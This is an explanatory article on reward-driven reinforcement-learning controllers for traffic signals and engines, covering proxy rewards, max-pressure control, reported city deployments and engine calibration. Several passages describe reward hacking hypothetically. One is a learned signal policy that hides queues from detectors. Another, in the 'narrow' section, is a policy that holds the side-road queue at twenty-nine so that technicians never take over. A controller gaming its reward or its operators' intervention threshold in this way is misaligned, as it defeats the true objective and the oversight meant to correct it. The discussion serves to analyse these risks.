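# Reward-driven controllers in traffic signals, vehicles and air traffic: can they be made safe by design?

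## What a reward-driven controller is

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and sets an actuator. It may set the phase of a traffic signal (the group of movements that have green together), the amount of fuel an engine injects, or the acceleration of a car under cruise control. Most controllers on roads, in vehicles and in airspace follow rules that an engineer wrote. A reward-driven controller follows a rule that a computer found by trial and error, usually in a simulator, by searching for behaviour that maximises a number called the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers have used it to build controllers for traffic lights, engines, vehicle following and keeping aircraft apart.

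The older kind of controller follows a fixed rule. A room thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, and does nothing else. A fixed-time traffic light is simpler still because it uses only a clock. It gives the main road 40 seconds of green and the side road 25, with a clearance interval between them, whatever the traffic. Both can work badly. At three in the morning the light holds a lone driver at red in front of an empty road, but an engineer can predict that failure by reading the rule.

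Each rule has a purpose, such as comfort or short waits, and the engineer translates that purpose into the rule by hand. With RL, the engineer instead writes a score for outcomes, and the training process produces the rule. This is attractive when nobody knows a good rule, for instance for twenty junctions whose queues run into one another. But the engineer no longer decides how the controller gets its results, and may not be able to work it out by inspecting the controller.

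### States, actions and the sum of rewards

Suppose a controller runs the signals at a junction between a main road and a side road, and makes one decision every ten seconds. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including how many vehicles are waiting on each approach, which road has a green light and how long it has been green. The action is either to keep the current phase or to switch. After each step, the controller receives a reward, a single number, which here could be the negative of the number of waiting vehicles. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers so that actions that tended to be followed by more reward become more likely.

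The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes reinforcement learning (RL) as a strategy for cases where an agent has an environment to "practise" in. A traffic signal controller trained this way isn't given the correct phase for each situation, so during training it has to try actions that look inferior, because it has no evidence of how well an action works until it tries it.

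The controller rarely observes the whole state. A detector in the road surface registers the vehicle above it but not the queue behind. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that almost all real systems have some hidden state, such as wear in a motor or build-up in a pipe, which often looks like drift or random noise in the controller's observations.

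A switch now changes the queues a minute from now, which makes the next reward alone a poor guide. RL therefore maximises a weighted sum over the future:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

The value of a policy π is the average total reward the controller receives by following π, with the second reward multiplied by γ, the third by γ squared, and so on. The average covers everything that could happen by chance while the controller follows π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

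Suppose the main road has green and vehicles are arriving on the side road. If the controller keeps the green, 4 vehicles are waiting after the first step, 6 after the second and 9 after the third. If it switches, the junction loses time while it clears, so 7 are waiting after the first step, but then only 4 and then 2. If the reward at each step is minus the number of vehicles waiting and the discount factor γ is 0.9, keeping the green is worth −4 − (0.9 × 6) − (0.81 × 9) = −16.69, and switching is worth −7 − (0.9 × 4) − (0.81 × 2) = −12.22. Switching is better, although it does worse on the first step. With γ = 0.5, the totals are −9.25 for keeping the green and −9.5 for switching, so keeping the green is better. The traffic is the same, but the designer has given later steps less weight, so the discount factor is as much a part of the task's specification as the reward is.

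Because J is an average, a policy that saves every driver a few seconds but traps an ambulance once a year could still have an excellent J. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that evaluators look at the worst case where it matters and report each component of the reward separately, since a reward usually balances several sub-goals and a single total hides the trade-offs between them.

### The reward and the purpose

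The people responsible for a junction want, roughly, everybody to get across safely, promptly and fairly. No detector measures this true objective, but training needs a number at every step, so the designer picks a measurable substitute, such as queue length, called the proxy reward. Queue length is an objective that a designer writes by hand, which is one of two origins of proxies listed in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026). The other is human feedback, from which an algorithm infers a reward.

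*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing "base policy" brings about. At a junction, the base policy would be the signal plan already in use. Under that plan, short queues at the detectors go with short journeys, which an engineer can check from records. But training searches among policies quite unlike the existing plan, and the correlation can break down there. A learned policy might, for example, hold cars on a stretch of road where no detector counts them, so that the measured queues get shorter while journeys get longer. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective.

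Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy meets this condition only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. Making the reward "narrower" by leaving terms out usually doesn't make it unhackable.

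That theorem shows only that, among all possible policies, there is a pair that the two rewards rank differently. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, this leaves open whether the policy that training produces does good or harm. Someone has to check that for each particular signal or engine.

### Four kinds of controller

Press reports use "AI" loosely for controllers that differ in when the computing happens and in what can still change once the equipment is in service. The risks depend on these differences.

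Controllers with fixed rules include thermostats, fixed-time traffic lights and actuated signal control, which extends or ends a green by set rules based on vehicle detectors. Actuated control is the usual practice that learned control must beat. Some fixed-rule controllers adapt. An engine control unit (ECU), the embedded computer that sets fuel, air and timing, typically keeps a running correction to the fuel quantity based on the oxygen left in the exhaust. It adjusts itself in daily driving, but it uses a formula and a target set by engineers, with no reward involved. The safety question for fixed-rule controllers is whether the rules are right for the situations they will meet, and engineers have good tools for answering it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its overview of AI safety that control theory has made it possible to validate aircraft and cars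 to an extremely low chance of failure, and that modern machine learning comes with no similar guarantee. EASA makes the same distinction in its concept paper, which does not target rule-based algorithms that already have certification.

Model-based optimisation at run time, best known in the form of model predictive control (MPC), has an objective much like a reward but does not learn from it. The controller uses a mathematical model of the traffic or the vehicle to calculate the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, takes new measurements and calculates again. According to *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025), MPC can enforce constraints explicitly. For example, a minimum gap to the car ahead can be a condition that every solution must meet, whereas a reward would usually express it as a penalty that other gains might outweigh. *Optimization, Optimal Control,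 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) identifies two weaknesses: each calculation must finish before the control deadline, and the optimiser may favour actions that exploit an error in the model. The second is a hazard of optimisation in general, even in controllers that do not learn. An assessor of MPC therefore has to check how good the model is and what the controller does when a calculation finishes late.

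A policy trained offline and then frozen moves most of that computation to the training stage. In service the controller only evaluates its network, which is fast. The two approaches are alternatives for the same tasks, and *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites direct comparisons of them for both traffic control and adaptive cruise control. Most deployed RL is frozen, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, whose examples include the control of stratospheric balloons and of tokamaks, the magnetic vessels in fusion experiments. A large safety advantage of freezing is that the policy in service is the one engineers tested. However, the policy may meet situations that training never produced, and nobody can read its behaviour in them off the network's parameters as one reads a timing plan.

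Finally, a policy can keep learning after deployment. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual RL as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues argue that many real deployments fit this definition, because the world is too complex for any finite training phase to cover and an agent that ignores the rewards it still receives performs worse than it could. Their two working examples are Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, deployed in 2021, which updated itself from live outcomes, and Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developers update it from users' responses every one and a half to two hours.

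The Lyft and Cursor examples do little to support letting a signal controller learn in service at a junction. A bad decision at Lyft means a slow pick-up, and a bad one at Cursor means a suggestion that a programmer ignores. Learning in service also requires a reward that can still be measured after deployment, but a signal controller trained on the exact position of every simulated car may have only a few detectors in the street. Even Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. If a controller keeps learning in service, its policy may have changed within a week of a test, so the result may no longer apply. The controller also experiments on the public as it learns, and a faulty sensor can corrupt its policy as well as a single decision.

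### What "narrow" means here

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) treats narrow AI as the counterpart of general AI. A signal controller is a narrow system with one task, and it might have a few dozen sensor inputs and a handful of phases to choose from. An engineer can list all its possible actions and rule out the unacceptable ones in advance, so that the policy never gives green to two conflicting movements.

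The controller's inputs also include nothing that represents its operators, such as the traffic engineer or the technician with a key to the cabinet, or the switch inside the cabinet. Worries about systems that make plans about the people who supervise them therefore barely apply to a controller like this.

A weaker version of the problem can remain, though. Suppose technicians take over by hand whenever the side-road queue passes thirty vehicles, and the reward drops while they are in charge. Training on that experience could produce a policy that holds the queue at twenty-nine indefinitely. This could happen even if the policy has no representation of technicians, because the data link queues above thirty with lower reward. Narrowness limits what a controller can do and represent, but it does not make the reward correct.

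### Why infrastructure is unforgiving

A controller that brakes late can hurt someone, unlike a program that plays a board game badly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that almost all physical systems can damage themselves or their surroundings. The danger would be smaller if controllers could learn cautiously from a little experience, but *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most RL algorithms need millions of interactions. The junction with a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so one million would take about 116 days and ten million more than three years, with real people waiting through every experiment.

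Engineers also cannot speed up training by running copies of the system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that there is often only one instance of a real system and no separate place to train. The remaining options are to train in a simulator, whose errors the policy inherits, or on logs from the previous controller. Those logs contain few violations of safety limits because the previous controller mostly stayed within them, and in many cases the operators take the limits for granted and never write them down.

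In a road network, a signal that quickly clears its own queue sends vehicles to the next junction, which may have no room for them, so a reward that counts only local queues can improve while traffic across the city slows.

Signals, roads and aircraft stay in service for decades, far longer than the conditions under which a policy is trained. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the world changes after deployment, all of which can happen at a junction. First, the controller's own actions change traffic, as when drivers learn that one route has become quicker and crowd onto it. Second, outside conditions change as detectors age or a housing estate opens. Third, goals change, and a council that once wanted cars through quickly may now want priority for buses. Fourth, events occur that were absent from training. The dangerous ones are rare and very harmful, and a policy may treat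 them as impossible. Retraining a frozen policy deals with each of these changes only after somebody has noticed it.

### The central question

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced. CSET uses the same division. For a reward-driven controller, whether design can make it safe comes down to three matching questions:

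1. Is the reward right, in the sense that a policy which collects more of it also serves the true objective better?
2. Does the policy behave acceptably outside the conditions of its training?
3. Can something else stop it when it does not?

The last of these departs a little from CSET's account, in which assurance concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand the system. Understanding helps before deployment and after an accident, but much less in the half-second a car has to brake. The car then depends on a safety layer, meaning any mechanism outside the policy that checks the policy's actions and can replace them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues allow for a watchdog controller of this sort but hold that designers should not explicitly rely on it. Traffic signals illustrate one reason for their caution. A safety layer that forbids conflicting greens will never intervene against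 a policy that keeps the side road waiting all afternoon, because each of the policy's actions is legal.

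## How learned traffic signals work and where they are used

A learned policy at a junction requests a signal phase, and equipment in the roadside cabinet carries out the request only when fixed timing rules allow it. Those rules are older than RL and apply to every kind of signal control, so a learned policy differs from other methods only in how it chooses which phase to request. Researchers have trained such policies in simulators in many ways. Judging by accounts that cities and companies gave in 2025 and 2026, the policies are rare on the street, even where the lights are labelled "AI".

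### One decision, step by step

The cycle starts with detectors, usually wire loops under the road surface, radar units or cameras. These vary a lot in what they can measure. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, designed a controller for a junction in Kuwait, where the authorities' fixed sensors count vehicles but cannot track individual ones. Elsewhere, a camera may cover only the last stretch before the stop line. If a queued car takes up about 7 metres, a 20-metre zone holds about three cars per lane, so a queue of thirty produces the same reading as a queue of three.

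A program combines the readings into the state, from which the policy chooses an action. Some policies choose whether to keep the current phase or switch, others select the next phase, and Alsaqabi's sets how long each green lasts. Designs also differ in what the neural network computes. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the network estimates the total future reward that would follow each possible action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Alsaqabi used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the network outputs a probability for each action and training changes these probabilities in small, capped steps.

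The cabinet then checks the request. A minimum green stops a phase from ending before drivers have time to react to it, and a maximum green limits how long the other movements wait. A yellow and then a short all-red separate conflicting phases, giving vehicles already in the junction time to clear it. Many signal programs also fix which phase may follow which. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how policies trained in one simulator perform when conditions change, reproduced the phase rules that US agencies use. Some of its settings ruled out about 43% of switches between phases. The strictest allowed only one phase to follow each phase, so the policy could choose only when to switch. When a policy requested a forbidden phase, the simulated equipment dropped the request and kept the current phase.

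Each phase change reduces green time because it requires a clearance period of yellow and all-red. If clearance takes 6 seconds, a policy that switches at every ten-second decision leaves the signal green 40% of the time, while one that switches every thirty seconds leaves it green 80% of the time. A policy trained in a simulator that allowed instant switching will probably switch far too often on the street. Some real controllers also run a countdown before a new phase starts, and with a countdown of 20 seconds the policy has to decide again before its last request has had any effect. Separately, a device called a conflict monitor checks the lamp circuits and ends normal operation if two conflicting greens appear.

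Training adds one step to the cycle, in which the simulator moves the traffic forward and a program computes the reward for what happened. A frozen policy in service runs without one, so designers can base the reward on quantities that no street detector measures.

### What the reward counts

Researchers mostly judge a signal controller by average travel time. They can't measure a journey's travel time until the journey ends, often many signal decisions after the one that caused the delay, so they usually train the controller with a proxy reward.

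| Reward | What the program computes after each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Minus the number of stopped vehicles | Counts a driver who has just stopped the same as one who has waited three minutes |
| Delay | Minus the time lost compared with driving through freely | Needs the speed or position of each vehicle |
| Waiting time | Minus the time the vehicles now present have spent standing | Needs a record for each vehicle |
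| Throughput | The number of vehicles that cross | Barely separates good policies from bad ones in light traffic, when everybody gets across in the end |
| Pressure | Minus the imbalance between vehicles on the approaches and on the exits | Ignores how long anyone has waited |

A program can measure drivers' total standing time in seconds by counting the stopped cars in the queues once a second and adding up the counts, without tracking individual cars. A policy that minimises this sum therefore minimises total standing time, apart from the effect of discounting.

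The total does not show how the waiting is divided among drivers, however. Suppose one car on the side road has waited 120 seconds and ten cars on the main road have waited 10 seconds each. A reward based on queue length gives the main road ten times as much weight as the side road, while one based on accumulated waiting time gives the side road slightly more, by 120 to 100. Choosing between these rewards is a decision about fairness, which the designer makes even if nobody at the council has discussed it. Agencies also care about emissions and safety, as Al Rafi and colleagues note, but simulators can measure only some of these.

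### The max-pressure rule

Signal controllers first used pressure in a fixed rule that involved no learning. Tassiulas and Ephremides developed the idea in 1992 for sending packets through wireless networks. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) traces its use at junctions to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Varaiya (2013).

The pressure of a phase is the number of vehicles waiting upstream minus the number already on the roads they would enter. At each decision, the rule gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose the north-south phase would serve queues of 12 and 8, and these feed roads that hold 3 and 9 vehicles. Its pressure is

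$$(12-3)+(8-9)=8$$

The east-west phase would serve queues of 10 and 7, which feed roads that hold 1 and 2, so its pressure is

$$(10-1)+(7-2)=14$$

The controller gives east-west traffic the green, although only 17 vehicles wait there and 20 wait north-south, because vehicles in one of the north-south queues would enter a road that already holds more vehicles than that queue. An ordinary actuated controller cannot take this into account because its detectors cover only the roads leading into the intersection.

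Varaiya's version is slightly more general:

$$p(\text{phase})=\sum_{(l,m)} c(l,m)\Big[x(l,m)-\sum_{k} r(m,k)\,x(m,k)\Big]$$

The first sum covers every movement the phase serves, each from a road l to a road m. The queue for that movement is x(l,m), and r(m,k) is the share of vehicles on road m that will continue to road k. The factor c(l,m) is the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue discharges on green, so wide approaches get more weight. If the north-south queues in the example discharged twice as fast as the east-west ones, north-south would have the higher total, 16 to 14.

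The rule's main attraction is a theorem about what engineers call maximum stability. As *C-MP* (2024), which extends the rule to coordinate neighbouring signals, defines it, a control rule has this property if it can serve any demand that some admissible strategy could serve. A demand is feasible if some sequence of phases gives every movement more capacity, in the long run, than it has arrivals:

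$$\bar d(l,m)<\bar S(l,m)\,c(l,m)$$

Here d̄ is the average arrival rate and S̄ is the share of time the movement has green. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive from one direction and 900 from a conflicting one, and each approach discharges 1,800 an hour on green. The first needs green for more than 33% of the time and the second for more than 50%, so the demand is feasible if clearance takes up less than the remaining 17%. Max pressure then keeps the queues bounded, and it needs no demand forecast or central computer. Kouvelas, Lioris and colleagues (2014), who studied the rule on a main road with a series of signals, note that centralised systems are cumbersome to install and maintain.

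The idea of the proof is to follow the sum of the squares of all the queues. When one vehicle moves from a queue of x to a queue of y, that sum changes by

$$(x-1)^2-x^2+(y+1)^2-y^2=-2(x-y)+2$$

The sum of the squared queue lengths falls fastest where x − y is largest, and the rule favours those moves. Moving one car from the queue of 10 to the road that holds 1 lowers the sum by 16, while moving one from the queue of 8 to the road that holds 9 raises it by 4. If the demand is feasible, the expected sum falls whenever the queues are long enough, which keeps the average queue length bounded.

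The theorem assumes a simplified road network. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, most versions assume that arrivals at the edges of the network are independent and follow a fixed distribution, that average turning ratios are known, and that each turning movement has its own queue. They also assume that queues take up no space, so a road can hold any number of cars. Rush hour violates the assumption about arrivals, but the assumption about space probably matters most, because it fails when the network is full, which is when good control is most valuable.

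In *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control*, Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) found that when roads have limited room, junctions waste green time and congestion spreads backwards. Suppose 40 vehicles are waiting to enter a short road that is full with 10. The pressure is the difference, 30, which is higher than the pressure of 12 from a queue of 12 vehicles facing an empty road. The 40 vehicles get the green light but cannot move, while the 12 that could move have to wait. Gregoire and colleagues adjusted the pressure to account for each road's capacity, which improved performance in their simulations as congestion grew.

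Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits average queues but not how long any one driver waits. A single car about to enter an empty road has a pressure of 1, so it can wait for as long as the main road's pressure is higher. The original rule can also run phases in any order, which drivers and many agencies dislike, though researchers have since proved stability for a version that keeps to a fixed cycle.

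### Pressure as a reward

PressLight, a learned controller that Hua Wei and colleagues published in 2019, uses pressure to calculate a reward after each decision, whereas max pressure uses it to compare phases beforehand. The reward is minus the absolute value of the total pressure over all the movements at the junction. A DQN then learns which phases keep that total close to zero over time. PressLight divides each vehicle count by the number of vehicles the road can hold, but plain counts make the arithmetic easier to follow.

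In the example above, the junction's total pressure is 8 + 14 = 22. Suppose east-west gets the green, five vehicles cross from each of its two queues, and nothing else moves. Each crossing takes one vehicle off an approach and adds one to an exit, so it lowers the total by 2. The ten crossings lower the total to 2, and the reward is −2. Ten vehicles crossing north-south would give the same reward. But if the north-south exit that holds 9 vehicles has room for only one more, only six can cross and the reward is −10.

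The immediate reward therefore mostly reflects how many vehicles got across. The policy can learn to prefer emptier exits only from blockages like this one, or from the consequences of later steps over repeated trials in the simulator. Learning from later steps may let it do better than the fixed rule, which considers one decision at a time. However, the stability theorem covers only the fixed rule, not a neural network trained on a related quantity.

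Pressure also leaves out vehicles that have yet to arrive. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cars waiting north-south and one waiting west-east. A controller trained on pressure gives north-south the green, but if four more cars will reach the west-east approach within 30 seconds, west-east is the better choice. A policy can learn the usual rhythm of arrivals from its training, but this doesn't let it anticipate a one-off surge, such as a crowd heading for a concert. Xu and colleagues therefore predict arrivals from the routes planned in navigation services and add these predictions to both the state and the reward. Their experiments showed consistent improvements, but the method makes the signal depend on a supply of route data.

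### SCOOT and SCATS

Cities had signals that adapt to traffic long before anyone tried RL on them. The best-known systems, SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), date from the late twentieth century. Both keep adjusting the cycle (the time for one full round of phases), the split (how green time is divided within the cycle) and the offset (the time between greens at neighbouring junctions). Adjusting the offset lets a group of cars pass several signals without stopping. SCOOT predicts queues from detectors placed well upstream and makes small changes that should reduce delays and stops, according to its traffic model. SCATS measures how fully traffic uses each green and rebalances the timings accordingly.

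Engineers wrote these procedures and their targets. The timings change throughout the day under a fixed rule, and neither system learns from a reward. Alsaqabi puts the reduction in travel time at up to 10–20% when the systems are well calibrated, and notes that they need many sensors, central computing and regular human supervision.

A learned controller is worth using only if it beats this, or at least beats actuated control. In a simulation based on hourly traffic counts from Kuwait, Alsaqabi's policy reduced average delay by 46% relative to fixed-time control and by 34% relative to actuated control. If delay under fixed timing is 100, it is 54 under the policy and about 82 under actuated control. Ordinary detectors and fixed rules therefore cut delay by about 18% without any learning, well over a third of the policy's reduction. The policy still outperformed the alternatives when demand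 rose or fell by 15% and in weekend traffic. However, the study simulated only one junction and did not compare the policy with SCOOT or SCATS, because the region hardly uses adaptive control.

City announcements usually compare a new system with fixed timing, or do not say what it replaced. Any competent system that responds to traffic could be expected to improve on fixed timing by about 15 or 20%.

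### What cities have installed

A new AI system controls traffic signals at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district, according to *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), an article on the local news site 千龙网. A large AI model analyses traffic volumes, queues and congestion. The system produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can give a congested approach 1 to 15 seconds of extra green. At 13 of the junctions, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21% after the launch and a congestion index fell by about 19%. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes the same technology at ZKBRAIN, a company in the district. A later 千龙网 article, *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), describes Sidaokou as the first place in Beijing to use a large AI model for signal control.

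A large model is not necessarily a reward-driven controller. Producing 200 candidate plans sounds more like a search at run time than a frozen policy that picks a phase every few seconds, and 千龙网 mentions no reward in its account of the 19 junctions. It also does not say who measured the gains, and it compares them with the easiest baseline to beat, traditional lights that keep one timing around the clock.

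*Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully a system in Tongzhou, another Beijing district. The lead contributors to this case study include staff of two municipal bodies. The system replaced fixed-time lights. Off-peak, each junction adapts on its own. Between off-peak and peak hours, the system coordinates greens so that a driver who has stopped once gets through the next three or four junctions. At peak times, it adjusts the whole area together and diverts traffic at the edge. Engineers designed these modes, and the study describes no learned reward.

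Zhang and colleagues report that average speed rose by 15.6% and travel time on main roads fell by 32.5%, based on internet data and the city's own traffic equipment. A 15.6% rise in speed shortens a journey of fixed length by only about 13.5%, so either the main roads improved far more than the average or the two figures cover different periods or data. The diversion may also explain some of the improvement, since traffic inside an area speeds up when fewer cars enter it.

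The mapping company Amap uses a third approach in Beijing, which needs no new roadside equipment. It uses the movements of its navigation users to suggest signal timings to the traffic police, at nearly a hundred junctions so far, according to IT之家's report *高德发布“云控红绿灯”系统*. By Amap's own figures, time spent stopped fell by 19.4%. At one junction, the gain came from adding a separate green for traffic from one direction, which a traffic engineer might have done with the same data.

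Shanghai's police say average speed rose by 12.9% with a "traffic congestion management model" at 360 junctions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). The police describe the model as trained, but it may not be reward-driven, because models that forecast traffic from past records are also trained. Busan's figures are easier to interpret because they include absolute values. A trial of real-time signal control there reduced the delay per vehicle at each junction from 13.9 to 12.5 seconds, a 10.1% improvement, according to 정's *AI가 최적 신호 찾아 정체 감소…부산시, 스마트 교통체계 구축* (2026).

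At a junction in Herzliya, Israel, the "AI" uses camera data to choose among ten preset timing plans, according to סרוגים, in *יחסוך המתנה המיותרת*. At a later stage, the system is to propose new plans by machine learning, and traffic engineers will examine and approve each one before it runs. This makes the system somewhat slower to respond, but ensures that an engineer has read every timing plan in use.

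Some of the most detailed published results come from the Tees Valley in north-east England. The Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) credits FUSION, an adaptive system made by Yunex Traffic, with saving 5,000 hours of travel in a year at six monitored sites, out of the 57 where it runs. One junction on the A174 accounts for 2,780 of those hours. The announcement describes FUSION as predictive and responsive to live conditions, but does not mention a learned reward or give a baseline.

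The scale of the saving is also hard to judge. Spread over six sites and 365 days, 5,000 hours comes to about 2.3 hours per site per day. If each site carried an assumed 20,000 vehicles a day, the average driver would save about 0.4 seconds. Yet the authority also says that waits fell by 50% at some hot spots, and its earlier announcement, *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025), reported 54% shorter waits in the afternoon rush hour at one junction in Stockton. These reductions could be consistent with the 5,000 hours if that total covers only a sample of vehicles or the benefit falls in a short part of the day, but a reader can't tell which explanation applies.

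The same region also runs a "digital twin", a computer model of the road network that constantly compares live traffic with how traffic should be running. Press reports call this system AI too. According to *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley*, a page by the software's supplier, Aimsun, the twin triggers prepared responses such as pre-approved timing plans. *Tees Valley AI traffic twin helping to reduce delays*, in Highways News, cites the BBC in reporting that delays fell by 13.7% over six months of the pilot. Wherever both systems affect the same traffic, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

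An official of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority forecasts that planned AI upgrades will help reduce congestion by at least 10%, according to *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The official said other projects would also contribute to the improvement. The authority is still connecting all its signals to one control centre.

Projects that certainly involve a learned reward are much smaller. In Lemgo, Germany, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-INA trained a policy by RL for a real junction and prepared it for a street trial, but the 10 to 15% improvement in traffic flow they announced in 2022 came from simulation. Other groups have used hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real control unit to simulated traffic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite work that tested learned control on commercial signal controllers this way.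 They note that each such project serves a single site and tests everything at once, so it is hard to tell which precaution helped. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can show whether the cabinet's timing rules allow a policy's requests, but the simulated drivers still behave as the simulator's programmers expected.

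## Learned control inside the vehicle: engines and cruise control

Carmakers routinely test control units against simulated engines, so researchers who train engine controllers already have the hardware-in-the-loop equipment that few signal projects use. They also collect experience much faster. A signal controller makes a decision every few seconds, whereas a cylinder in an engine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute fires every 80 milliseconds, or 45,000 times an hour. At that rate, researchers can train a policy on a real engine in an afternoon, as long as no action it tries damages the engine.

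### How an engine control unit works

In a diesel car, the ECU reads the accelerator pedal, the engine speed, and the pressure, temperature and mass of the incoming air. It translates the pedal position into a torque, and the torque into a quantity of fuel for each stroke. It then works out how much air that fuel needs by taking a base value from a stored table and correcting it for conditions such as outside temperature and hard acceleration (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026, *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*). A lower-level controller then adjusts the throttle, the turbocharger and the exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve, which returns some exhaust to the intake, until the engine draws in the target amount of air.

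Engineers call the stored table a calibration map. At 2,000 revolutions per minute, a map might specify 400 milligrams of air per stroke for 20 milligrams of fuel, and 500 milligrams for 30 milligrams of fuel. For 25 milligrams of fuel, the ECU interpolates and uses 450 milligrams of air. A cheap processor can do this almost instantly, and an engineer can plot the whole map on one page.

Choosing the entries is hard because the goals conflict. Too little air leaves combustion incomplete, so the engine produces soot and loses power, while the extra oxygen from too much air raises peak temperatures, which produces nitrogen oxides (NOx) and strains the turbocharger. Opening the EGR valve reduces NOx by lowering the peak temperature, but the returned exhaust replaces fresh air, which increases soot.

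Calibration engineers resolve these conflicts by measuring, analysing and adjusting until the engine meets its targets. If an engine has five adjustable quantities and the engineers try ten values of each, testing all 100,000 combinations for one minute each would take 69 days of continuous running. They would then have to repeat the work for cold starts, high altitude and every other car model with the same engine. In practice they fit statistical models so they can measure far fewer points, but Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026) still write that the time and cost "explodes" when calibration has to cover the complete operating range. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, expect the effort to become unacceptably large as powertrains grow more complex. Both groups develop automatic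 alternatives, so they have some reason to stress the problem.

### What the reward contains

A reward for engine control is usually a weighted sum of penalties:

$$R=-w_1(L-L^*)^2-w_2F-w_3N-w_4S-w_5P$$

Here L is the load or torque the engine delivers and L* is what the driver requested. F is the fuel used, N the NOx, S the soot, and P a penalty for breaking a limit, such as the limit on how fast cylinder pressure may rise. The designer picks the weights w. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines* (Sharma, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the fullest versions, which adds up load error, pressure rise, NOx, soot, the size of the control inputs (including the injection times of both fuels) and a large penalty for leaving a safe region.

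Some of these quantities come from sensors and others from models, depending on where the engine is running.

| Term | On a research engine | In a production car |
|---|---|---|
| Load or torque | Calculated from a pressure sensor inside the cylinder | Usually estimated by a model, because few cars have that sensor |
| Fuel | Calculated from injector opening times or measured by a flow meter | Calculated from injector opening times |
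| NOx | Measured in the exhaust, with some delay | Measured on many modern diesels once the sensor is warm |
| Soot | Measured with laboratory instruments | Mostly modelled |
| Pressure rise | Calculated from the cylinder pressure sensor | Rarely available |

A hardware-in-the-loop rig burns no fuel, so every emission figure comes from a model. Kampmeier and colleagues trained a policy with penalties for NOx, soot and error in turbocharger pressure, using emissions from a simulated engine. They had fitted the simulation to measurements from a real engine and a real car, but a policy trained this way can gain reward as easily by exploiting an error in the soot model as by reducing soot.

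Sharma and colleagues trained their policy on a neural network that predicts the engine's behaviour, so during training the reward used predicted values for every measured quantity. On the real engine, the policy observes load, NOx and pressure rise, but not soot, even though soot in the reward helped shape the policy. If the real engine produces more soot than the network predicted, the controller has no soot reading with which to correct it.

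The weights in the reward determine how the policy trades one pollutant against another. Suppose a change of setting would remove 0.10 grams of NOx over a journey and add 0.02 grams of soot. The policy will make that change unless the reward penalizes a gram of soot more than five times as heavily as a gram of NOx. Emission law limits each pollutant separately and doesn't specify how to weigh one against another, so the designer has to find weights that keep the engine within every limit. Kampmeier and colleagues set theirs by hand, which they list as a remaining limitation.

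### Learning on a real engine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine at RWTH Aachen University. In this engine, a mixture of air, petrol and hot leftover exhaust ignites by itself when the piston compresses it. This combustion is clean and efficient but erratic, because the exhaust left over from one cycle affects the next. The researchers used the engine itself because the available models are not accurate enough to train on.

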